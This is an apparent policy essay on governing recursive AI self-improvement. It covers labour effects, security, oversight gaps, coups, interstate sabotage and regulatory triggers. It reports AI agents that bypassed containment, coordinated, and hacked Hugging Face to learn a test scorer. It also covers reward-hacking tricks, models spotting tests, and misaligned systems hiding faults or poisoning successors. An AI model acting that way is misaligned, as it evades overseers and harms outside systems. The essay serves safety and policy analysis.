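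The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, though graduates are much more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests that something other than AI has weakened the job market for young people generally, but AI could still have made it worse in particular occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap they found persists after they control for remote work with data that Lambert and Schindler supplied. They also report that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, and that the gap was still widening in 2026, after Lambert and Schindler's data end. Remote work and AI may also be connected causes. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work split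 junior jobs into routine tasks that machines could then take over. AI may well have reduced hiring in some occupations, but these studies can't establish by how much.

These studies compare occupations by their exposure to AI tools, regardless of how those tools were made, so none of them measures the effect of AI systems improving AI systems. Even if AI caused the whole 19 percent gap, a researcher trying to isolate that effect would still have to estimate how much later the same tools would have arrived if people had done all the research.

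### Measures to prepare in advance

A government can prepare for a fall in wages without knowing whether recursive improvement will cause one. It could tie new measures to outcomes, such as labour's share of income, so that they take effect whatever the cause. Some measures need more work in advance than others.

| Measure | What a government can enact ahead | What can start later |
|---|---|---|
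| Tax on capital or computing | Definitions, reporting and a low or zero rate | A higher rate if labour's share falls below a set level |
| Public ownership stakes | Buying shares, or the right to shares at a fixed price | Regular payments to residents |
| Wage insurance | Eligibility rules, funding and a payment system | Payments when a worker's pay falls |
| Steering technology | Research funding and rules that reserve some roles for people | Limits on automation in particular fields |

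A heavy tax on all capital could hurt workers if it came too early. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, investment raises wages while labour is scarce, so discouraging investment lowers them. Under full automation, more capital no longer raises wages, and this objection no longer applies. That favours a low rate at first and a higher one later. A tax on computing alone would also raise the ceiling on pay slightly, since a 20 percent tax would make $5 of computing cost $6. But it would also make useful AI more expensive, and companies might move their computing abroad.

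Restrepo suggests either redistributing the income from computing through a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing its returns. If a public fund owned a tenth of all computing power, and computing earned 60 percent of national income, the fund would receive 6 percent of national income. A government that waited for clear evidence of an explosion before buying would probably have to pay much more. Buying early risks choosing companies that fail, so a broad fund would be safer than a stake in one developer.

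Private savings would help some people. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of Americans have a net worth above $100,000, and explosive growth would quickly make them multimillionaires. Whether it would depends on what they own, since a house may not rise in value as much as shares in an AI company. People without savings would get no such gains.

**Wage insurance** pays workers part of the difference when they move to a lower-paid job. If a worker's pay falls from $30 to $20 an hour and the insurance covers half the loss, the worker receives $5 an hour for a limited period. The worker doesn't have to prove that AI caused the loss. Wage insurance suits the sudden losses in Restrepo's model, but temporary payments are a poor remedy for a permanent fall in wages, and a fund that relies on contributions from wages would shrink as claims grew. Wage insurance also can't help young people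 whom firms never hired, because they have no previous wage to insure.

Korinek has worked with Joseph Stiglitz on steering technological progress, which means encouraging innovations that raise the demand for labour. Governments would have to start early, since they can't easily reverse research that companies have already done. It can also be hard to tell which innovations raise that demand, because the same AI system might help one employee and replace another.

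Korinek and Suh model a blunter policy that slows automation. In their 20-year AGI scenario, a planner who wants wages to grow as fast as possible begins to hold automation back in year 14, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced. A government able to tax and share that output could make workers better off by allowing automation, so the case for slowing it depends heavily on doubts that the government would share the output.

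### Income across countries

AI services can cross borders more easily than the tax revenue they generate. Suppose a call centre in a poor country pays workers $3 an hour, and AI can do an hour of the same work for $5 of computing. Switching would not save the centre money. If a year later the computing costs 50 cents, the workers will cost more than the AI, and the income from replacing them may go to chip owners and AI companies abroad.

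A universal income in the United States would not help those workers. Their governments could tax purchases of AI services or invest a national fund in foreign AI companies, but the poorest countries have little money to invest. Countries that have minerals or energy that are scarce worldwide might do better, because in Korinek and Suh's model the owners of a fixed resource earn more as output grows. Even if their wages fell, people in countries with neither could still gain as consumers, for example from cheap medical advice where doctors are scarce.

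## Security, oversight and the concentration of power

A government can still raise a tax or extend an insurance scheme after wages have fallen. It would find it much harder to correct a mistake once a dangerous virus was spreading, a company had lost control of its AI systems, or a small group had taken power. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could increase all these risks, because safeguards often depend on slow human and physical work that AI can't speed up much. But attackers and anyone trying to seize power may also depend on slow steps.

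### Attack and defence

Biology is the clearest example. AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to patients one at a time. Suppose a vaccine takes three months to design and twelve months to produce and distribute. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast, the total falls only from 15 months to a little over 12. An attacker whose main difficulty was design would gain much more from the same speed-up.

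The order in which abilities arrive could make this worse. Suppose a model that can help make biological weapons appears six months before its developer has reliable safeguards against misuse. At ten times today's pace, AI would advance as much in those six months as it now does in five years.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that attackers have the advantage in biology. They point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas in 1995, and fear that AI could give such groups the expertise they lack. Some AI systems without safeguards already outscore experts on virology tests. But a high score doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon, which also requires materials, equipment, laboratory skill and physical steps that are slow to carry out.

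Chan and colleagues expect that defence can keep pace with attack in software, because AI can speed up both. Defenders can use a model to find flaws before criminals do. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. The company also says that the bottleneck in defence has moved from finding flaws to fixing them. Somebody has to check that a repair breaks nothing else, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it.

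Fixing software flaws can take years in power grids and water systems. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that some of these systems can't stop running for an update, some depend on old software that a repair might disrupt, and some use programs whose makers have gone out of business. Frequently updated programs, such as the Chrome browser, are much easier to protect. Protecting a water company with old control software may therefore be more like running a vaccine programme than updating a browser, since it also depends on slow work by people.

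An attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. AI could reduce this advantage over time by removing flaws from new programs before anyone uses them, but organisations would still have to repair or replace old programs.

### Fewer people who can check the work

People who stop doing AI research lose chances to notice problems, and eventually the skill to recognise them. One Anthropic employee quoted by the company had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These individual remarks don't show how common the problem is.

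Rapid progress would leave even skilled reviewers little time. In Chan and colleagues' example of a tenfold speed-up, the last four doublings in software quality take just over three months. If research continued during a three-month safety review in that period, the software would be almost 16 times better by the end.

AI systems can do some of the checking. Anthropic found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that caused past incidents on its claude.ai website. The review would have missed the rest, however, and the bugs were all accidents. A misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might hide its faults. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and say that recent systems have become harder to oversee.

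They also fear that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors, for example by tampering with their training data. Anthropic likewise warns that today's rare cases of misalignment could compound as models build new models. If each new system had a 1 percent chance of having a serious fault that reviewers miss, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 10 percent over ten generations and 40 percent over fifty. Faster research would produce more generations each year, so reviewers would have to improve faster to keep the yearly risk constant.

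More capable AI systems could be better at finding faults. Anthropic thinks they might solve alignment problems that people have not solved, or stop development if they couldn't. The company's supervision experiment with Claude agents is an early sign that AI can help with safety research.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control doesn't by itself mean that control is inadequate, because the safeguards may have started with a wide margin. A gap that stays the same may also already be unsafe. They want separate evidence for each step between an initial failure and a permanent catastrophe, including evidence that people could not intervene or recover. Hendrycks and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They call loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people let fully automated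 research run at full speed. They argue that present safeguards are unreliable and that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages without risking disaster. These are good reasons for concern, but they don't establish how likely a loss of control is.

### What the Hugging Face incident shows

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems without human direction. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

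OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". The incident is strong evidence that a leading company can lose track of its own agents. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI connected it to its own agents. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was.

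OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved that monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so this is weak evidence that the software would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

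The incident is less direct evidence about automated AI research, because the agents were not designing a successor and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to find out what they could do. In a later test, the company found that the standard ChatGPT set-up and instructions could make such attacks more than 100 times less likely. But METR concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the original test's automated scorer worked. Automated researchers would often work towards automatic scores too, and agents in the NanoGPT tests also used tricks that a human maintainer would reject. A laboratory that ran thousands of automated researchers could therefore face similar behaviour.

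Investigating the incident was itself a hard oversight problem. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says any important removals are noted in it. The investigators had more than a thousand very long records to examine, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

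### When a four-month lead becomes forty

Elections, courts and military rivals limit power only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. Today, a lead in AI rarely lasts long. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 finding by Epoch AI that open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. But if progress speeds up and the rival stays four months behind, the gap in capability grows:

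4 months × 10 times today's pace = 40 months of progress at today's pace

| Pace of the leader | Gap if the rival is 4 months behind | How quickly the rival must follow to keep the gap as small as today |
|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 4 months of progress | 4 months |
| 3 times | 12 months of progress | 40 days |
| 10 times | 40 months of progress | 12 days |

The 40-month gap appears only after the leader has kept up the tenfold pace for four months. In Chan and colleagues' example, progress reaches that pace only near the end. A rival four months behind at that point would be missing what would take about 20 months to achieve at today's pace. Its software would still be about 23 times worse than the leader's, whereas the same four-month lag at today's pace would make it less than twice as bad.

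Fast copying could stop the leader in AI from staying ahead. A rival might study the leader's published models, hire its staff or steal a trained model. If the leader kept its best systems for internal use, however, rivals would have less to study. Copying can keep companies and states in balance, but it can also give criminals the same capabilities. Better protection against theft reduces that danger but helps the leader keep its advantage.

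A large lead in AI also does not guarantee a large lead in military power. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology much, since scientists would still have to run experiments and companies would have to build supply chains for specialised materials. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI revealing the location of nuclear submarines, which would weaken a rival's ability to retaliate against an attack. Finding the submarines would probably require equipment at sea as well as better software. Hacking involves fewer such delays, so a lead in AI might become decisive there first.

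Uneven progress could give governments more time to respond, but not if AI systems became good at hacking before they became good at other work. Governments would then have a serious security problem before they had most of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Taking power with less help

A small group could also use AI to take power within a country. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this risk in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Drawing on that work, Chan and colleagues argue that automating important state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation someone needs to seize or keep power. Today, such a person needs soldiers, police officers and officials, who can refuse an order, delay it or warn the public.

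If a plot needs 500 people, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is less than 1 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, that chance rises to about 82 percent. Real plotters would choose people they trusted, but the example shows how large organisations can restrain their leaders even when very few members object.

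People with secret or privileged access to the best AI systems might be able to take power before the state automates its work. Chan and colleagues suggest that they could use AI to persuade key decision-makers. Opponents could use AI to detect and resist such an attempt, provided their systems were nearly as good. Systems that refused illegal orders would preserve part of the check that soldiers and officials now provide, but someone would have to ensure that the systems' owners could not secretly remove this restriction.

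This danger could arise without an intelligence explosion. A government that replaced its officials with obedient AI systems over twenty years would also need fewer people's consent. An explosion would give courts and legislatures less time to respond, and could leave fewer people in control of the best systems.

### Sabotage between states

A government that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead might attack to prevent it. Such thinking has precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

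Hendrycks and colleagues think rival states could fear two outcomes of fully automated AI research. The country doing it might keep control of a vastly superhuman system and dominate everyone else, or it might lose control and endanger everyone, including itself. Either prospect would give other states a reason to sabotage the project. They could secretly interfere with training, launch cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this threat to discourage states from trying to dominate through AI. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

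*Superintelligence Strategy* also recognises that such a standoff needs careful management. States would have to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, place data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff of this kind is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. A software-driven explosion would be hard to see, because a company could automate its research on chips it already had, without putting up new buildings that satellites could photograph. If the pace of progress nearly tripled in about three months, as it does at the end of Chan and colleagues' example, an intelligence agency might have to choose between acting on weak evidence and acting too late.

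*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a state could enforce mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) only by threatening ballistic attacks, which would be dangerously unstable. Security that protects a trained model from theft could therefore make war more likely. But the paper also argues that MAIM has an advantage over an unrestrained race, since mutual deterrence would slow down both sides.

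The incentive to attack depends on what governments believe, so a state might strike because it expects an intelligence explosion, even if r is below 1 and none is coming. Fear of falling behind could also make governments accept more danger from their own systems. Before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of losing control above 10 percent, more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

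### What would come sooner, and what delay would cost

Faster AI research could also bring large benefits sooner, including medical cures and perhaps technologies that don't yet exist, such as large-scale manufacturing that assembles products atom by atom. Anthropic thinks more capable AI might help researchers run more productive clinical trials.

Faster drug discovery would save lives even if trials took as long as they do now. Suppose researchers need five years to find a drug and eight to test it. If AI cuts the search to six months, patients get the drug four and a half years sooner. A drug that saves 100,000 lives a year would then save 450,000 more people.

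If a pause in AI development delayed the start of that search by a year, patients would get the drug a year later, and about 100,000 people whom it could have saved would die. The loss would be smaller if many promising drugs were already waiting for trials, because finding another one sooner would only lengthen the queue.

A pause could also postpone vaccines, software repairs and safety research. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. The value of a pause would depend on how people used the time. Building vaccine factories and replacing old control software in water systems, for example, would improve safety far more than just waiting.

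## Whether rules should be set before the capability matures

A government can regulate a technology before anyone knows what harm it will do, or wait until the harm is obvious and the technology is much harder to change. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*). By the time the need is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and the people who profit from it resist controls. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, gives the example that millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone started cleaning them up.

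The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Waiting doesn't guarantee good evidence either. According to the report, models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

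Collingridge thought some control over technology was still possible. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he wanted governments to make decisions they could correct later, and to keep several technical options open instead of relying on one. He also thought that many small units allowed more flexibility than a few very large ones with expensive, specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI fits that advice badly because it depends on a handful of companies and enormous data centres.

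### When waiting is worth the cost

Keeping options open matters most when a mistake is permanent. Suppose a technology would bring a country $10 billion a year for ten years if it is safe, but there is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, it would bring no benefits and do $200 billion of irreversible damage. The government can allow it now, or wait a year and find out whether it is safe.

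allow it now: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = $40 billion

wait a year: 0.8 × 90 = $72 billion

Waiting gives up a year of benefits but avoids the damage, so it is worth $32 billion more. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open "option value".

Allowing the technology now becomes the better choice if the country can undo its mistake. If it could stop using a dangerous technology after a year, with only $20 billion of damage, allowing it now would be worth $76 billion, slightly more than waiting. Waiting is also a poor choice if nobody learns anything in the meantime. A government that waited a year and then allowed the technology without knowing any more would get only $32 billion on average.

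Delay can also do permanent harm. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) object to the strictest form of the precautionary principle, which would forbid anything that its developers can't prove safe. They argue that it ignores the harm a ban can do, such as blocking powerful AI that might have prevented a pandemic or a nuclear war. Winter also co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper on the intelligence explosion, so this objection comes from someone who takes the danger seriously.

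### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be dangerous. If it did, it would do more damage the more capable it was, and some sectors that had switched would be unable to go back. People become more confident that the technology is safe as years pass without a disaster.

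In this model, a sector should switch when:

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × lasting loss

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which the danger becomes apparent if it exists, and η is the chance that the sector then cannot stop using the technology. The lasting loss is the total future cost of being unable to stop, in today's money.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, λ is 5 percent and η is 50 percent. The two technologies start equally productive, and the old one improves by 2 percent a year. A disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output. The table applies their formula to two growth rates for the new technology, assuming no disaster happens.

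| Years without a disaster | Remaining probability of danger | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology's greater potential justifies quicker adoption only in the early years, when faster growth helps the new technology pull ahead of the old one. Later, faster growth mainly increases the possible damage. The model discounts future income by 4 percent a year, so if damage grows by 3.8 percent a year, damage far in the future counts almost as much as damage today. A short delay also sacrifices relatively little, because most of the benefits lie far ahead.

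The result reverses if the damage would be smaller than the sector's output with the new technology: faster growth then calls for faster, though still gradual, adoption. Faster adoption can also be best if rules can prevent misuse. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast no matter how few sectors use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, trials in a few sectors could be better than waiting.

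Firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this. Suppose a disaster would cost society four times a sector's output but cost the firms in it only twice their output. At the lower growth rate, the formula gives a starting tax of about 71 percent of the sector's output. Regulators may lack the information to set a different tax for every sector, but they could instead keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

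The model is a better guide to where people should use AI than to how fast companies should develop it. It assumes that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, but a company that stopped using AI in its own research would also slow the improvement of AI. The mathematics also works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the 4 percent discount rate, and in an intelligence explosion it might well grow faster. The example's periods of 40 to 60 years therefore have no bearing on how long a government should hold back automated research.

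### The cost of starting late

Suppose an oversight body takes 24 months to build, and clear warning of a dangerous capability comes 6 months before the capability arrives. A government that waits for the warning to start building will have its oversight body 18 months after the capability arrives. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the warning would be about as short.

Building early pays if:

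probability of need × loss avoided > cost of building early

If the body costs $500 million and would avoid a loss of $100 billion, it is worth building if the chance that the country will need it is above 0.5 percent. If the body has only a one in ten chance of preventing the loss, the required probability rises to 5 percent. Its cost must also include any harm it does. If it always prevented the loss but its rules delayed $5 billion of benefits, the required probability would be 5.5 percent.

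Winter and Bullock therefore separate preparing to regulate from regulating. They want governments to recruit experts, arrange secure ways to test models and share information, and write flexible legal powers. Governments would impose strict rules only once the need was clear. If this groundwork takes 18 of the 24 months, a government that has already done it can finish the remaining work in the 6 months after the warning.

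Winter and Bullock also say that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on such preparation, since even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the money. This goes too far because the experts are scarce, as Winter and Bullock point out, and a useless programme could take them away from a useful one.

### What governments could leave to later AI

People have less reason to prepare if better AI will soon do the work for them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers the argument that alignment is the only problem worth working on now, because nothing else will matter if a misaligned superintelligent AI takes over, and people can ask an aligned one to solve everything else.

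MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that waiting makes sense for some problems. If AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, people gain little by searching harder without it today. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late.

Other problems could arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might seize power using AI well short of superintelligence. The group would then control the superintelligent AI that came later, so nobody else could use that AI to restore the balance of power.

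Some solutions are also available only for a while. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligent advice might not speed this up much. Rivals may find it easier to agree to share power before they know who will have it. Suppose two countries have an equal chance of developing superintelligence first. Both might prefer a treaty that guarantees the loser 20 percent of the gains to an all-or-nothing gamble. Once one country has won, it has no reason to sign. The treaty would help only if it bound the winner, which is hard to ensure when the winner could overpower everyone else.

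AI companies hope to leave much of the alignment problem to AI. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, calls fully automated alignment research close to a contradiction in terms. He reasons that people would still have to align the AI that did the research, and that this would be their last contribution. He does think people should get some help from AI.

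Governments may need to prepare early even for problems they plan to leave to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that British and American officials who work on sensitive matters can't easily use the most powerful models. If changing procurement and confidentiality rules takes a year, the officials who have to act on AI's advice could get it too late, even if everyone else has it in time.

### What happened with nuclear power

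Nuclear power shows how early precautions can work. Engineers could not rely on experience to make reactors safe, because severe accidents are rare and even one could be catastrophic. They built several layers of protection into equipment, operating procedures and training, so that a single failure would not cause a disaster. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as a remarkable success. The only large commercial reactor failure in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. At Chernobyl, which had a dangerous design and poorly trained operators, about 35 people died soon after the accident, and scientists expect about 4,000 more to die early from cancer.

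Nuclear regulation also did harm. Winter and Bullock say that it arguably made nuclear power too expensive to compete, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more nuclear power could have prevented. People disagree about how much of the expense comes from regulation, but even a modest effect could have led to many deaths. One estimate in *Social Control of Technological Risks* is that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010. Judging nuclear regulation only by radiation deaths would leave out these deaths from pollution.

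The article attributes the safety record partly to having a small number of reactors, run by technically competent organisations. Frontier AI development is similar. But the article also finds that risks are harder to manage when a technology's capabilities are broad and poorly defined, as AI's are. Engineers knew they had to prevent a meltdown, but nobody can list all the ways automated AI research might go wrong.

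### Bad rules and misused powers

A mistaken rule can outlast its purpose. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was meant to regulate home taping, but Winter and Bullock note that the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They warn that changing course can be difficult and costly once a government has committed to an approach. Option value therefore applies to rules as well as technologies. In the example of the $10-billion-a-year technology, a ban nobody could lift would be worth nothing, which is worse than allowing the technology at once. An expiry date reduces the danger of being stuck with a bad rule, because legislators have to renew any rule they want to keep.

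Established companies may shape rules to keep out competitors, whether the rules are written early or late. By Collingridge's reasoning, an industry gains money and political influence as its technology spreads, so its lobbying is weaker early on. But the officials who write early rules know less about the technology and may depend on the companies for technical advice.

Emergency powers are also easy to abuse, for example by a government that wants to slow every company except one it favours. Yet an unprepared government might claim even broader powers in a crisis. Winter and Bullock expect better-informed governments to be less heavy-handed. Legislators could set limits beforehand, such as court review and equal treatment of all companies above a certain size. As with the treaty between rivals, people are more likely to agree on such limits before they know who will hold the powers.

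Advance restrictions delay benefits even when officials use them honestly. An alternative is to make companies pay for harm after it happens. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that such liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability is least suited to the largest disasters. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth, so the prospect of paying would not make it careful enough.

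### Choosing a trigger

A government could avoid some of these drawbacks by passing a rule now that takes effect only when AI crosses a measured threshold. For example, a law could require outside review of new AI research systems once AI does half the work of AI researchers. Companies would know what to expect, and the requirement would cost them little if AI never reached the threshold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest using the 50 percent figure to mark the start of an intelligence explosion. Without an agreed marker, they fear, each small advance will seem too modest to justify a response. But whether a company has reached the threshold depends heavily on how AI's share of the work is defined. By Anthropic's own index, in August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research, which is about halfway to the threshold, but did large chunks of the work, or more, in over 90 percent,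 which is far past it.

The trigger also has to be set early enough to leave time to respond. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of work that Claude led rose by 25 percentage points between March and August 2026, or 5 points a month. If the share kept rising at that rate, work on a measure that took six months to put into effect would have to start when the share was 20 percent for the measure to be ready when it reached 50 percent.

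A low threshold gives more warning but causes more false alarms. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an explosion is coming, and that a warning sign appears in 90 percent of cases where one is coming and 20 percent where none is. The sign would appear 27 percent of the time, and two out of three alarms would be false. A one-in-three chance of an explosion could easily justify an inspection, but it might not justify halting all AI research. Governments could therefore attach mild measures to early signs and keep severe ones for stronger evidence.

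Companies might also try to stay below the threshold, for instance by having people formally approve work that AI systems had done. Thresholds based on cost, like those based on computing power, go out of date. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model for a leading system. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, with oversight by elected officials.

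People may not agree on what a trigger is meant to detect. At an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI in October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks some members were imagining better versions of today's AI, some were imagining AI that runs factories and robots, and others were imagining AI whose reasoning people could not follow. Measuring AI's software skills might give warning of the first outcome but reveal little about the other two.

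### When two rivals must decide

Even a good rule may achieve little if a rival goes ahead. Conitzer models this as a game between two parties, such as companies or countries, which each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains 1. Each start also does expected damage of r to both parties. If the damage adds up, one party's payoffs are:

| | The other party starts | The other party holds back |
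|---|---|---|
| It starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| It holds back | −r | 0 |

Starting changes a party's own payoff by 1 − r whatever the other party does, so both start if r is below 1. If r is 1/4, each ends up with 1/2, which is better than the 0 each would get if neither started. If r is 3/4, each ends up with −1/2, although both could have had 0 by holding back. This case is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If r is 3/2, starting harms even the party that does it, so neither starts.

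The damage from separate attempts might not add together. If recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, a second attempt adds no risk, and each party loses r once whether one starts or both do. The table compares the two assumptions.

| Expected damage (r) | If the damage adds up | If a second start adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and gain 1/2 | Both start and gain 3/4 |
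| 3/4 | Both start and lose 1/2 | Both start and gain 1/4 |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either neither starts, or both start and lose 1/2 |

In the bottom right cell, each party does best by copying the other. If one starts, the other loses 3/2 by holding back and only 1/2 by joining in. Conitzer compares this to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other may as well enjoy some too, since the house is already in danger. He thinks the tenants would get into this position mainly out of habit, just as AI companies are used to pushing ahead.

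An agreement would need different terms in each case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each party gains by cheating, so the agreement needs monitoring and penalties. In the flammable house, each party wants to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, so reliable information may be enough. If r is 1/4, an agreement not to start would make both parties worse off.

The parties may also disagree about r. Suppose a second start adds no damage, and one party believes r is 1/4 while the other believes it is 3/2. The optimist starts whatever the other party does. The pessimist then starts too, because it expects the damage anyway. Better shared evidence about the danger could prevent this, even without a treaty.

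Conitzer does not estimate r, but he reports that most people at the FAR.AI event would put it well above 3/2. He also argues that nobody understands the risks well enough to call recursive self-improvement safe. His game has two parties, which make a single choice, whereas several companies are now automating their research bit by bit. But he notes that people could turn this process into a clear decision by defining a red line. A measured trigger could serve as that line if the parties agreed on it before any of them crossed it.

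## Measures proposed and adopted so far

Governments and companies have begun to build some of what a measured trigger would need. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that partly cover the AI systems companies use internally, and outside evaluators now work at Anthropic. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models after one of them got past the controls meant to contain it. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and OpenAI itself decided when to pause and resume training.

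### What companies could measure

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far a company has automated its research and how well people still oversee it. The indicators are partly about the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

Automation could narrow or widen this gap. AI systems leave detailed records of their work, and a company can monitor them constantly, which human staff would not accept. But they also produce more work to check. Suppose a team can carefully review 1,000 changes to a program each week, and AI raises the number of changes from 1,000 to 4,000. The team now reviews only a quarter of them. Even if AI makes half as many mistakes per change as people did, the total number of mistakes doubles.

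Eight of the indicators come from a company's records or surveys of its decisions.

| What the company would track | What a change could mean |
|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes on computing power | A rise may mean that machines are replacing staff |
| How it divides computing power between activities | More for running AI internally suggests more automation |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Fewer researchers may mean more automation and less review |
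| How researchers spend their time | Less time on checking means less oversight |
| Actions AI may take without human approval | A longer list increases the need for oversight |
| AI's role in major decisions, such as starting a training run | A larger role increases the need for oversight |
| Defects in AI's work, by how much review it had | More defects mean that review is falling behind |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | More attempts increase the need for oversight |

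The other six are tests of AI's research skills, trials comparing AI systems with people and mixed teams, tests for misalignment, tests of the company's monitoring, yearly gains in computing efficiency, and staff surveys. Surveys could show whether AI speeds up safety teams as much as it speeds up the teams that make models more capable. Safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure.

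A single indicator can mislead. If a company spends $1 billion on staff and $3 billion on computing power, computing takes 75 percent of the budget. If it then triples its spending on computing and hires nobody, the share rises to 90 percent, but the company may only be using the extra chips to train larger models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends reading the indicators together. A larger role for AI in major decisions would be much more worrying, for example, if defects in its work were also increasing.

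Companies can compile their headcount and spending fairly easily. Tracing defects takes the most effort, because a company has to label AI's work and record who reviewed it. Some figures could also reveal trade secrets, so the group suggests that governments collect them confidentially and perhaps publish only industry totals.

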